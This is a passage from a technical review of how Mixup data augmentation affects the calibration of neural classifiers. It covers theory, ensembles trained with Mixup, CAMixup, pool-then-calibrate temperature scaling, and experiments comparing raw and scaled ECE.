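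ρ ≈ ‖θ‖² / (‖θ‖² + p/n)

With few examples per dimension, θ̂ is too long, so every score is too large and the classifier is overconfident. As p/n goes to zero, ρ goes to 1 and the overconfidence disappears.

The last step puts blended examples into the average. Multiplying out (λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ)(λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ) and averaging over all pairs gives

θ̂(Mixup) ≈ (1 − t)θ̂, where t = 2 × the average of λ(1 − λ)

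The leftover term is the mean input times the mean label, and it is negligible because the classes are balanced. For λ drawn from Beta(α, α), t = α/(2α + 1), which is 1/3 at α = 1. Mixup shortens the estimate, which helps if the estimate was too long and scaling by 1 − t moves the scores closer to ρ, but hurts if the estimate was already about the right length.

Take θ of length 1 and α = 1, and consider the inputs for which the standard classifier reports a confidence of 90%. The formulas above give:

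| p/n | ρ | Actual accuracy | Standard confidence | Mixup confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 81% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Near 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |

At p/n = 0.5, Mixup happens to make confidence match accuracy exactly. At 0.1, it makes the classifier underconfident, though a much smaller α of about 0.11 would have matched confidence to accuracy. The benefit theorem guarantees only that a suitable amount of mixing exists, and fixing α = 1 in advance may miss it. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is never more than 1/2, so Mixup can at most halve the scores and cannot fully correct a classifier with ρ below 1/2.

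In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) found a similar pattern for label smoothing and related penalties in linear classifiers. These penalties give each example a finite best logit, so the weights settle at a finite length instead of growing without limit, as they otherwise would when trained on separable data. In these classifiers, the direction of the weights determines the predicted classes and their length determines the confidence. In simulations with a simple squared penalty, switching the penalty on changed the direction abruptly, but strengthening it further mostly changed the length.

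### Learning from unlabelled data

The same analysis extends to pseudo-labelling, which trains a classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and trains again on all the data. In the Gaussian model, pseudo-labels improve calibration when the classes are well separated and labelled data is scarce relative to the dimension, but worsen it when labelled data is plentiful.

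Extra pseudo-labelled data can hurt calibration because the pseudo-labels depend on the same noise as the inputs. If noise pushes an input across the boundary, it gets the label of the side where it landed, and the average counts it as evidence for that class. In one dimension with θ = 1, the average converges to about 1.17 as the amount of pseudo-labelled data grows, so the estimate stays too large and the classifier is overconfident. Using Mixup in the final training round shrinks the estimate, and under mild conditions some amount of Mixup provably lowers ECE.

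The accompanying experiments used an 18-layer ResNet and treated half of each training set as unlabelled. Pseudo-labels alone improved calibration in two of the four reported tests and harmed it in the other two. Adding Mixup with α = 1 to the final round improved calibration both where pseudo-labels alone had helped and where they had harmed it.

### Experiments on width and depth

To connect the theorem to neural networks, *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* reports experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One series fixed the depth at 8 hidden layers and varied the width from 10 to 3,000 units per layer. Another varied the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers, with 400 units per layer when the training images were randomly cropped and flipped and 80 when they were not. All experiments used α = 1. Mixup consistently reduced ECE in the larger networks but sometimes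 increased it in the smaller ones.

This matches the predicted pattern, with the number of parameters as p, but it only moderately supports the theory. Larger networks are more likely to be overconfident for many reasons, and anything that lowers confidence would then help them more. The experiments also varied only the size of the network, so they did not test the effect of n, which would have required varying the number of training images while keeping the network fixed. Fully connected networks are also an unusual choice for photographs, and Mixup may start to help at a quite different network size in a ResNet.

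### Where the theorem stops

The Gaussian classifier computes an average and does not minimize a loss, so the theorem does not describe a network trained by gradient descent. An extension covers much more complicated data, produced by passing Gaussian inputs through a nonlinear function. But it assumes that one has already learned a good approximate inverse of that function, and the classifier on top is still an average.

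In other models, a small p/n does not rule out overconfidence that Mixup could remove. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when its training examples far outnumber its parameters and its assumptions about the data are correct.

The simple model covers one kind of distribution shift, in which the class centres move from ±θ to ±θ′ after training. Some amount of Mixup still lowers ECE provided that (θ′ − θ)ᵀθ is at most p/(2n). This condition restricts only shifts that push the classes further apart along the old direction, which make the task easier and so reduce overconfidence. The model does not cover blur, new scanners or inputs from unknown classes.

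The theorem explains how Mixup can beat an uncorrected classifier, but its biggest practical gap is that it gives no reason to prefer Mixup to temperature scaling after training. In the Gaussian model, multiplying θ̂ by 1 − t is the same as dividing every logit by T = 1/(1 − t), so Mixup at α = 1 amounts to temperature scaling with T = 1.5. Fitting T on held-out data would find the right correction directly, with no ceiling on t and no need to guess α. The paper suggests Mixup for cases with too little data to recalibrate afterwards, which is reasonable, although choosing α well needs held-out data too. The equivalence is specific to this model. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) describes classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, for which temperature scaling can fail and Mixup can still help.

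## Deep ensembles trained with Mixup become underconfident

The results so far concern single networks. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (2020), Wen, Jerfel and colleagues found that combining Mixup with ensembles, which average several networks, raised accuracy but made calibration on CIFAR several times worse. The combination had looked likely to improve both, because averaging networks was by then a standard way to do so and Mixup seemed to do the same for a single network.

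### Accuracy and calibration on clean test images

The main experiments used WideResNet 28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels per layer, and three kinds of ensemble. The deep ensembles averaged four separately trained networks. The other two kinds are cheaper:

- BatchEnsemble trains four members that share most of their weights. In each layer, member k multiplies the shared weight matrix, entry by entry, by the matrix rₖsₖᵀ, where rₖ and sₖ are two vectors of its own. An extra member adds two vectors per layer instead of a whole matrix.
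- MC-dropout (MC for Monte Carlo) needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. MC-dropout keeps doing this at test time and averages the predictions over 20 random choices.

Wen and colleagues chose α = 1 for CIFAR after a search. The table lists accuracy, then ECE. CAMixup, discussed below, is their remedy.

| Ensemble and dataset | Standard training | Mixup | CAMixup |
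|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.66%, 0.78% | 97.11%, 6.15% | 96.95%, 1.92% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 82.7%, 2.1% | 83.90%, 9.42% | 83.68%, 5.22% |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.22%, 1.8% | 96.98%, 6.4% | 96.94%, 1.2% |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 81.85%, 2.8% | 83.12%, 9.7% | 83.02%, 2.3% |
| BatchEnsemble, ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 77.0%, 2.0% | 77.5%, 2.1% | 77.4%, 1.5% |

With Mixup, the deep ensemble was right 97% of the time on CIFAR-10. If all of its expected calibration error (ECE) came from underconfidence, its average confidence was about 91%. Plots for CIFAR-100 support that assumption. Of the four models plotted, only the two trained with Mixup were underconfident, and the BatchEnsemble was more underconfident than the single network. MC-dropout showed the same pattern on both CIFAR datasets. The methods also ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10 under two calibration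 measures with less statistical bias than ECE.

The ImageNet result is much weaker. Wen and colleagues tested only BatchEnsemble there, and the rise from 2.0% to 2.1% is too small to establish harm, although they count it as the same problem.

They found the CIFAR results surprising because Thulasidasan and colleagues had reported in 2019 that Mixup improves the calibration of single networks. But the appendix to that paper had already shown single networks becoming underconfident at α = 1. Experiments in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) also show a single network's confidence dropping quickly as α grows. The ensemble members were therefore probably underconfident before averaging.

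### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose four ensemble members choose between classes A and B, and they give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The last member predicts B with a confidence of 0.7, so the members' average confidence is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7)/4 = 0.85. The ensemble averages the four probabilities for A, so it predicts A with a confidence of 0.75.

This can never go the other way. If pₘ(k) is the probability that member m gives to class k, and there are M members, then

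maxₖ (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘ(k)

Each member gives the class with the highest average probability at most its own top probability, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence. The two are equal only if every member ranks that class first or tied for first. If the fourth member had given A 0.6 instead of 0.3, both would be 0.825. Averaging therefore lowers confidence only on images where the members disagree about the class.

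Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, used this inequality to show that calibrated members need not make a calibrated ensemble. If every member is calibrated, the members' average confidence over a test set equals their average accuracy, and the ensemble's average confidence can be no higher. Ensembles are meant to be more accurate than their members, and if one is, its accuracy exceeds its average confidence.

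Averaging two networks' predictions ignores the extra evidence their agreement provides. For example, two networks might use different clues to sort images into two equally common classes. If each is right 80% of the time, always reports 0.8 confidence, and makes its mistakes independently of the other, they agree on 68% of images and are right on 94% of those (0.64/0.68). Their average confidence on those images is still 0.8. Real networks trained on the same images share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller for them.

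So averaging improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. In early work on deep ensembles they usually were, which is probably why ensembles got a reputation for good calibration in general. Mixup at α = 1 removes the overconfidence that averaging would otherwise correct.

### Label smoothing and two kinds of uncertainty

Label smoothing softens labels without blending images, so it can be used to test whether soft labels cause the underconfidence. Wen and colleagues trained all three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of smoothing. ECE got worse, particularly at ε = 0.2 and above. That is more smoothing than people normally use, but about as much as Mixup applies at α = 1.

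They attribute this to Mixup conflating data uncertainty with model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the image itself. If a photograph is so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog, more training images won't reduce the uncertainty. Model uncertainty comes from not knowing which of the many networks that fit the training data is right, and more data reduces it. Disagreement among ensemble members is a measure of model uncertainty.

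Most CIFAR images have one clear label, so there is little data uncertainty. Mixup's soft labels nonetheless lower a network's confidence on these clear images. This can help a single network, which would otherwise be overconfident and has no other way to represent model uncertainty. An ensemble already represents model uncertainty through disagreement among its members, so on this account adding Mixup counts the same uncertainty twice.

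Wen and colleagues illustrated the result with a toy experiment, in which they trained small networks on five clusters of points. An ordinary ensemble of four networks was extremely confident almost everywhere except at the boundaries between classes, even in an empty region where no data justified that confidence. The Mixup ensemble was confident only in narrow areas around the clusters.

The label-smoothing result shows that the problem isn't specific to blended images. Ensembles trained with AugMix, which keeps the original labels, did not become underconfident. But neither finding tests the claim about two kinds of uncertainty, because a simpler explanation predicts the same results. Soft labels and averaging may each lower confidence, and together lower it too much.

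### CAMixup

Standard Mixup uses the same α for every class, though some classes are harder than others. CIFAR-10 classifiers do well on cars and ships and worse on cats and dogs. Confidence adjusted Mixup, or CAMixup, uses this difference to decide which classes to mix:

1. Set aside some labelled images for validation (2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images).
2. After each epoch, compute the network's accuracy and average confidence on the validation images of each class.
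3. In the next epoch, apply Mixup to images of the classes on which confidence is at least as high as accuracy. Leave images of the other classes unmixed, with their one-hot labels.
4. Repeat until training ends.

CAMixup adjusts to the network's confidence in each class. If the network becomes underconfident about ships, CAMixup stops softening the labels for ships, so the network's confidence can recover. In a BatchEnsemble trained for 250 epochs on CIFAR-10, CAMixup applied Mixup to easy classes such as cars and ships in fewer than 10% of epochs, and to hard classes such as cats and dogs in more than 80%.

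With BatchEnsemble, CAMixup kept nearly all of Mixup's accuracy gain and had a lower ECE than standard training on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the Mixup ensemble's ECE from 6.4% to 1.2%. It also worked on ImageNet, even though it has to estimate accuracy and confidence separately for each of the 1,000 classes.

Deep ensembles improved too, but CAMixup still left them with more than twice the ECE of ordinary deep ensembles on both CIFAR datasets. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Mixup makes deep ensembles even worse calibrated than BatchEnsembles. Deep ensembles were worse calibrated in the runs that combined Mixup with AugMix, but with Mixup alone they had a slightly lower ECE than BatchEnsembles (6.15% against 6.4%, and 9.42% against 9.7%).

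The averaging inequality suggests another reason. The members of a deep ensemble train separately, so CAMixup presumably moves each network's confidence towards that network's accuracy. Averaging well-calibrated members then makes the ensemble somewhat underconfident again. The members of a BatchEnsemble share most of their weights and are likely to disagree less, so averaging would reduce confidence less.

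CAMixup also treats all images of a class alike, even though some are easier to recognize than others. Wen and colleagues tried a version that chose individual images by how often the network had learned and then forgotten them. On CIFAR-10, it beat the class-based version on most measures for BatchEnsemble and MC-dropout, but the researchers could not reproduce the improvement on CIFAR-100.

### Averaging first, then fitting the temperature

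Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found the same underconfidence at about the same time and proposed a simpler remedy. They focused on small training sets, for which overconfidence is usually severe and training many networks is practical. Their ensembles had 30 networks, each trained with Mixup at α = 1.

The table gives their results. The last column is the ensemble's ECE after fitting one temperature to its averaged predictions.

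| Dataset and number of images | Single network: accuracy, ECE | Ensemble: accuracy, ECE | Ensemble with temperature: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 66.5%, 7.3% | 70.7%, 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (5,000) | 46.8%, 5.4% | 55.3%, 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Eye photographs, for diabetic retinopathy (5,000) | 61.3%, 3.0% | 64.4%, 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet (1,000) | 78.7%, 14.5% | 80.9%, 18.2% | 3.5% |
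| MNIST, handwritten digits (500) | 89.3%, 6.4% | 90.5%, 8.4% | 2.1% |

Averaging the networks' predictions made ECE worse on every dataset. If all of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 was underconfidence, average confidence fell from about 41% to 38% while accuracy rose by 8.5 points. On that assumption, about two thirds of the increase in ECE came from higher accuracy, and the same calculation gives a similar share for CIFAR-10. ECE on CIFAR-10 was already 12.4% with four networks and only 13.9% with 15.

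The ensemble's predictions were still better overall on CIFAR-10, where the Brier score improved from 0.464 for a single network to 0.431 for the ensemble, even though ECE nearly doubled. Mixup was also clearly worth using with so little data, since a single network trained without it had an ECE of 20.7%, which was higher than even the underconfident Mixup ensemble's.

Mixup also caused other kinds of averaging to worsen calibration when Rahaman and Thiery used the full CIFAR training sets. With MC-dropout, ECE rose from 6.6% for the individual models to 7.6% for the ensemble on CIFAR-10, and from 4.9% to 9.1% on CIFAR-100. With SWAG, which samples networks from a distribution fitted to the weights seen during training, ECE rose by 1 to 2 percentage points.

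*Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) cites these two 2020 studies for the general claim that Mixup ensembles are worse calibrated than either a single Mixup network or an ordinary deep ensemble. The CIFAR results with α = 1 support this claim, but the ImageNet result gives it little support.

### The order matters

There are several ways to combine temperature scaling with an ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery compared doing nothing with three of them:

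- Fit a separate temperature for each network, then average the scaled predictions.
- Fit one shared temperature for all the networks, chosen so that the average of their scaled predictions is as good as possible.
- Average the predictions first, then fit one temperature to the average. They call this "pool-then-calibrate".

The first approach fails because, as Wu and Gales explained, averaging calibrated members produces an underconfident ensemble. The shared temperature avoids this by leaving each member slightly overconfident, so that their average is roughly calibrated. Pool-then-calibrate performed about as well and is a little simpler. It also keeps the ensemble's predicted classes, which scaling before averaging can change.

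In the four-member example, the ensemble gave class A a probability of 0.75. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises 0.75 to 0.90. The fitted temperature was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, as expected for underconfident ensembles.

Their clearest test of the order did not involve Mixup at all. They trained networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set without it:

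| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of these scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% |

Averaging the predictions of the same networks reduced ECE when the networks were overconfident but multiplied it by six when they were calibrated. Mixup and temperature scaling can each produce calibrated networks.

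Rahaman and Thiery also proved a version of this for two classes. Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to class A, and let y be 1 if the image belongs to A and 0 otherwise. They define a score as the average over images of

(y − p)² − p(1 − p)

If the classifier is calibrated, the expected squared error of a prediction p is p(1 − p), so the score is 0. A negative score indicates underconfidence. Expanding the squares shows that an ensemble's score is the average score of its members minus twice the variance of their predictions, averaged over images. An ensemble of calibrated members therefore has a negative score unless they all make identical predictions, and the score becomes more negative as their predictions differ more.

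The main weakness of the low-data experiments is that they had few images for fitting T, only 50 on CIFAR-10. Across different validation sets of that size, the final ECE of 4.9% had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so an unlucky choice of validation set could leave much of the error in place. Fitting T on the training images instead did not work, even with different amounts of Mixup applied to them.

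Rahaman and Thiery also argue that the temperature helps with unfamiliar images. In their experiment, the gap in median entropy between CIFAR-10 test images and images from visually different CIFAR-100 classes grew from 0.36 to 0.52. This is weak evidence of better OOD detection, because a temperature can widen the gap while hardly changing how the images rank by entropy.

### What each remedy corrects

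CAMixup changes what the networks learn, so it can lower confidence on cats while leaving it high on ships, which a single temperature cannot do. But it requires retraining, and although it corrects the individual networks, it does not correct the loss of confidence from averaging their predictions.

Pool-then-calibrate corrects the ensemble's overall confidence, whatever made it too low. It works on already trained networks and needs only some labelled images and a few moments of computing. But a single temperature can't fix opposite errors on different images, and Rahaman and Thiery saw signs of such errors. Test images less similar to the training images tended to get more overconfident predictions, regardless of the amount of Mixup.

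The two remedies can be combined. Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to CAMixup further lowered ECE on clean test images. Temperature scaling seems particularly worthwhile for deep ensembles, because CAMixup alone left them with an ECE of 5.2% on CIFAR-100. Someone who already has a Mixup ensemble should probably start with pool-then-calibrate, since it takes little compute, and consider CAMixup if the classes differ a lot in difficulty.

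### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly examined the averaging problem without Mixup. They support the explanation above, but they don't directly retest Mixup ensembles.

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño and La Niña in climate simulations. The individual networks were well calibrated. The ensembles were more accurate but had a worse ECE than almost all of their members, because they were underconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging, separately for each forecast lead time, brought the ensembles' ECE back into the range of their members'. So an ensemble of calibrated networks can become underconfident even without soft labels.

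The advice about order has held up fairly well. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) tested it on images, molecular graphs, tabular forest data and news articles. On CIFAR-10, giving each network its own temperature improved the individual networks but worsened the ensemble's ECE. A single temperature chosen for the whole ensemble lowered ECE on three of the four tasks, often only modestly, and could raise it on the molecular graphs. In a smaller comparison, applying this temperature before averaging rather than after made almost no difference.

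These results are for in-distribution data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling after averaging worked better on such data, but scaling before averaging worked better on shifted images, including for networks trained with label smoothing and an entropy penalty.

In the newest proposal, *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) argue that one temperature is not enough, because an ensemble can overstate data uncertainty while understating model uncertainty, or the reverse. Too much regularization, they say, usually has the first effect. Raising the temperature then makes the ensemble underconfident on ambiguous but familiar inputs, and lowering the temperature makes it overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

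Their method fits two numbers on held-out data. If fₘ is the vector of logits from member m and f̄ is the average over members, the adjusted logits are

[f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁

The method then applies the softmax to each member's adjusted logits and averages the results. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, while c₂ scales the differences between members, so its effect grows with their disagreement. Setting c₂ = 1 reduces the method to the single shared temperature that Rahaman and Thiery tested.

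Heiss and colleagues tried this on ensembles of fine-tuned language models for text classification and on image classifiers. On the text tasks, it reduced test cross-entropy by up to 15%, and on most of them an ensemble of five models with two constants beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. It also improved the ensembles' ranking of inputs by uncertainty, which temperature scaling after averaging did not change.

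For a Mixup ensemble, one might expect c₁ below 1, to undo the effect of the soft labels, and c₂ above 1, to keep the members' disagreement visible. This would be a more direct correction than a single temperature for the double counting that Wen and colleagues described. Heiss and colleagues did not test the method on networks trained with Mixup, so it is unknown whether it would beat pool-then-calibrate there.

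## Whether Mixup still helps after temperature scaling

Since temperature scaling can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, a fair test of Mixup should scale both the Mixup-trained network and the standard one. Wang, Li and colleagues ran this test in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*. Before scaling, Mixup was better calibrated than standard training in about 60% of their comparisons. After scaling, Mixup was worse calibrated in about 82%.

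### Raw and scaled ECE in 48 comparisons

The researchers compared Mixup with standard training using ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets: SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They set α to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, which gives 48 comparisons, and averaged each result over three runs. For temperature scaling, they held out 5,000 training images, or 10,000 on Tiny-ImageNet.

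Besides raw and scaled ECE, they reported an optimal ECE, which uses the temperature that gives the lowest ECE on the test images. All three use 15 bins. Finding the optimal temperature requires the test labels, so nobody could use it in practice. But optimal ECE is a lower limit for scaled ECE, so it can show whether a high scaled ECE comes from the network or from an unlucky choice of temperature.

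The table lists raw ECE, then scaled ECE, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Standard training | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 2.15, 0.50 | 3.96, 0.99 | 11.2, 1.23 | 14.8, 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.33, 0.65 | 2.57, 1.04 | 6.87, 1.15 | 12.1, 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10.9, 2.56 | 2.43, 1.76 | 10.8, 1.22 | 13.0, 1.25 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-152 | 11.7, 2.42 | 5.59, 1.67 | 3.85, 2.57 | 7.55, 3.52 |
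| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 21.6, 1.33 | 10.4, 2.08 | 3.29, 1.82 | 5.93, 2.00 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, light mixing lowered ECE before temperature scaling, while heavy mixing made it almost four times as high. After scaling, both had higher ECE than standard training.

Mixup had lower raw ECE than standard training in 29 of the 48 comparisons. Twenty-three of those 29 were on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where the standard networks had the most room to improve, with raw ECEs of 11% to 23%. On scaled ECE, Mixup was better in 7 comparisons, tied in 2 and worse in 39. On optimal ECE, it was better in 8 and worse in 40, so badly chosen temperatures do not explain the reversal.

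CIFAR-100 is the main exception. With α = 0.1, Mixup lowered scaled ECE for all four networks, from 2.4–2.6% to 1.4–1.9%. ResNet-18 also improved at the two larger values of α, but the deeper networks got worse. Standard training had its highest scaled ECE on this dataset, so there was more error for Mixup to reduce than on the others.

In the same results, standard training with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Mixup without it in 47 of the 48 cases, so Mixup was not a good substitute for scaling. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1, where the two were close (2.43% for Mixup without scaling and 2.56% for standard training with it).

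### How much a few tenths of a point matter

Many of the differences after scaling are small. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, going from 0.65% to 1.04% means that the average gap between confidence and accuracy grows by about 0.4 percentage points, which would matter in few applications. Scaling itself matters far more, since it reduced the standard network's calibration error from 3.33% to 0.65%.

Some of these differences could be noise. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a 32-layer ResNet five times on each of several datasets. Its scaled ECE had a standard deviation across runs of 0.19 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on SVHN. If the 2023 networks varied as much, the difference between two three-run averages on CIFAR-10 would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. The gaps of 0.29 and 0.39 points in the table are roughly two to two and a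 half times that, so they are suggestive but not conclusive. Even a perfectly calibrated network would, by chance, have a measured ECE of very roughly 0.4% on 10,000 test images.

Mixup did worse than the standard networks in all 12 comparisons on SVHN and in 11 of 12 on CIFAR-10, with one tie. This consistency is better evidence than any single gap. However, the 12 comparisons on each dataset are not independent, because the same four standard networks are used for all three values of α, so one lucky standard run would affect three comparisons.

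The CIFAR-10 result is clearer on adaptive ECE, which the paper's appendix also reports. Most CIFAR-10 predictions have very high confidence, so ordinary ECE, which uses bins of equal width, groups nearly all of them in the top bin and can hide errors there. Adaptive ECE puts the same number of predictions in each bin. On this measure, Mixup at α = 0.1 was worse than standard training by an average of 1.3 points after scaling, compared with 0.34 points on ordinary ECE.

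Mixup looks better when measured by cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, it had lower cross-entropy than standard training in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-100, and equal or lower cross-entropy in every comparison on CIFAR-10. It did worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Cross-entropy depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and on CIFAR-100 Mixup at α = 1 was 3.5 points more accurate on average. For someone who wanted both accurate predictions and good probabilities on CIFAR-100, Mixup plus scaling would have been the better choice, even though its scaled ECE was worse in half of the comparisons.

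### Later tests and the choice of baseline

*Calibration Bottleneck* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) tested Mixup again with α = 1, two networks and five runs each. Mixup had worse scaled ECE than standard training in seven of eight comparisons, though one of them was nearly a tie. The largest gap was on SVHN, where ResNet-18 had 1.95% with Mixup and 0.44% without. The exception was again ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where Mixup reduced scaled ECE from 2.61% to 1.18%.

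Wang and Zhang both worked on the 2023 study, so this isn't an independent replication. But *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023), from a different group, confirms that Mixup can be worse than standard training after scaling. It also notes that theories of Mixup and calibration would need to include temperature scaling, which makes the analysis much harder. However, *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* reports the opposite result for a particular kind of data.

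The 2024 experiments also show how much the comparison depends on the standard network's weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Wang and Zhang's standard networks used a fairly weak setting, the same as in the 2023 study. Making it five times stronger raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.8% to 77.3%, but also raised its scaled ECE from 2.6% to 4.6%. Mixup with the weak setting reached about the same accuracy, 76.9%, and was much better calibrated, with a scaled ECE of 1.2%. Stronger weight decay might worsen Mixup's calibration too, but the weak setting probably made the 2023 baseline hard to beat on scaled ECE.

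### Four partial versions of Mixup

To find out which part of Mixup harms scaled ECE, Wang, Li and colleagues started from Carratino and colleagues' decomposition of Mixup into shrinkage and noise. They tested four partial versions:

- Shrinkage only fades each image and softens its label by a fixed amount, with no noise.
- Mixed labels only leaves the image alone but blends its label with that of a random partner.
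- Mixing within a class blends two images with the same label, so the label stays one-hot.
- Mixed images only blends any two images but keeps the one-hot label of one of them.

The table gives the average change in scaled ECE and then accuracy, in percentage points, relative to standard training. The Tiny-ImageNet averages include two extra networks, both pretrained. The last row shows the remedy discussed below.

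| Training method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, α = 1 | +0.36, −0.40 | +0.13, +1.53 | +0.10, +3.55 | +0.51, −0.87 |
| Shrinkage only | +0.55, −0.32 | +0.91, −1.01 | +2.24, −3.92 | +1.26, −11.5 |
| Mixed labels only | +0.55, −0.06 | +0.78, −0.21 | +1.56, +1.50 | +1.14, −0.60 |
| Mixing within a class | −0.21, −0.78 | −0.11, +0.08 | −0.69, −1.12 | +0.13, −3.70 |
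| Mixed images only | −0.16, −1.12 | −0.21, +0.64 | −0.53, +0.18 | +0.27, −3.04 |
| Mixup inference in training | −0.11, +0.41 | −0.04, +1.41 | −0.53, +3.38 | −0.08, +1.83 |

The two versions with soft labels had the worst scaled ECE on all four datasets, while the two with one-hot labels beat standard training on three. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that soft labels cause the harm by penalizing confidence. However, the one-hot versions don't solve the problem, because they lose most of Mixup's accuracy gain on CIFAR and are less accurate than standard training on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet.

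The last of the four versions closely resembles the 2019 control by Thulasidasan and colleagues, in which training on blended images with hard labels did not produce Mixup's calibration benefit. The two results are compatible because the 2019 study measured calibration without temperature scaling. A network trained on one-hot labels can be very overconfident before scaling and still have a low ECE after temperature scaling lowers its confidence.

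The table also suggests that soft labels do less harm when they match the images. Mixing only the labels amounts to fairly heavy label smoothing, and on CIFAR-100 it raised ECE after temperature scaling by 1.56 points, while full Mixup raised it by 0.10. Full Mixup's labels vary with the images, so the network isn't trained to give every image the same confidence.

The results also count against the explanation in *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which attributes Mixup's calibration failures mainly to its unrealistic images and uses an image generator to produce more natural mixtures of two classes. The network trained on unrealistic blends with one-hot labels had a good scaled ECE, and the one trained on real photographs with mixed labels had a poor one, so unrealistic images alone do not seem to spoil scaled ECE. More realistic mixtures may still help, for example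 by making the soft labels more accurate.

### What a single temperature cannot repair

If Mixup halved all the gaps between logits, confidence would fall, but halving the temperature would restore the gaps exactly, and scaled ECE would be the same as without Mixup. Mixup can therefore raise scaled ECE only if it changes some gaps proportionally more than others.

Suppose a two-class network is right on 98% of easy images and 73% of hard ones. Its confidence matches these figures if the gap between the two logits is 4 on easy images and 1 on hard ones. Consider three networks with this accuracy:

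| Logit gap on easy images | Logit gap on hard images | Effect of temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | T = 2 gives 4 and 1, so both groups are calibrated |
| 2 | 0.5 | T = 0.5 gives 4 and 1, so both groups are calibrated |
| 2 | 1.5 | No temperature calibrates both groups |

The network in the last row no longer has the right ratio between its logits on easy and hard images, so no single temperature calibrates both. At T = 0.5, its confidence on hard images is 95%, far above its 73% accuracy on them. At T = 1.5, the hard images are calibrated, but confidence on the easy ones falls to 79%. Any temperature in between leaves the network overconfident on hard images and underconfident on easy ones.

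Wang, Feng and Zhang saw this pattern in 2021 with label smoothing and two other methods that discourage confident predictions. After temperature scaling, the networks were still overconfident on the images they were least sure about. The researchers also recorded when the network learned each training image for good, as a measure of the image's difficulty. Under standard training, the largest logit varied widely and tended to separate images learned early from those learned late. With label smoothing, nearly all these logits fell in a narrow range, and the two groups overlapped. The researchers describe this as a loss of information about how hard each image is.

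This probably explains part of Mixup's problem, since Mixup softens labels too. But there are some difficulties with it.

Scaled ECE does not directly measure lost information. In the example, a network with the same gap on every image would have lost all information about difficulty, yet a temperature could set its confidence equal to its overall accuracy and bring its ECE to 0. A high scaled ECE shows only that the confidence errors differ between confidence levels. Mixup's good cross-entropy on CIFAR also suggests that its probabilities remain quite informative there.

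Softer labels don't seem to fully explain the effect of α either. On CIFAR-10, scaled ECE was lower at α = 1 than at α = 0.1 for all four networks, but it should get worse as α increases if softer labels did all the harm. A larger α also makes the blends more varied, which may help the network learn how its confidence should change with the image.

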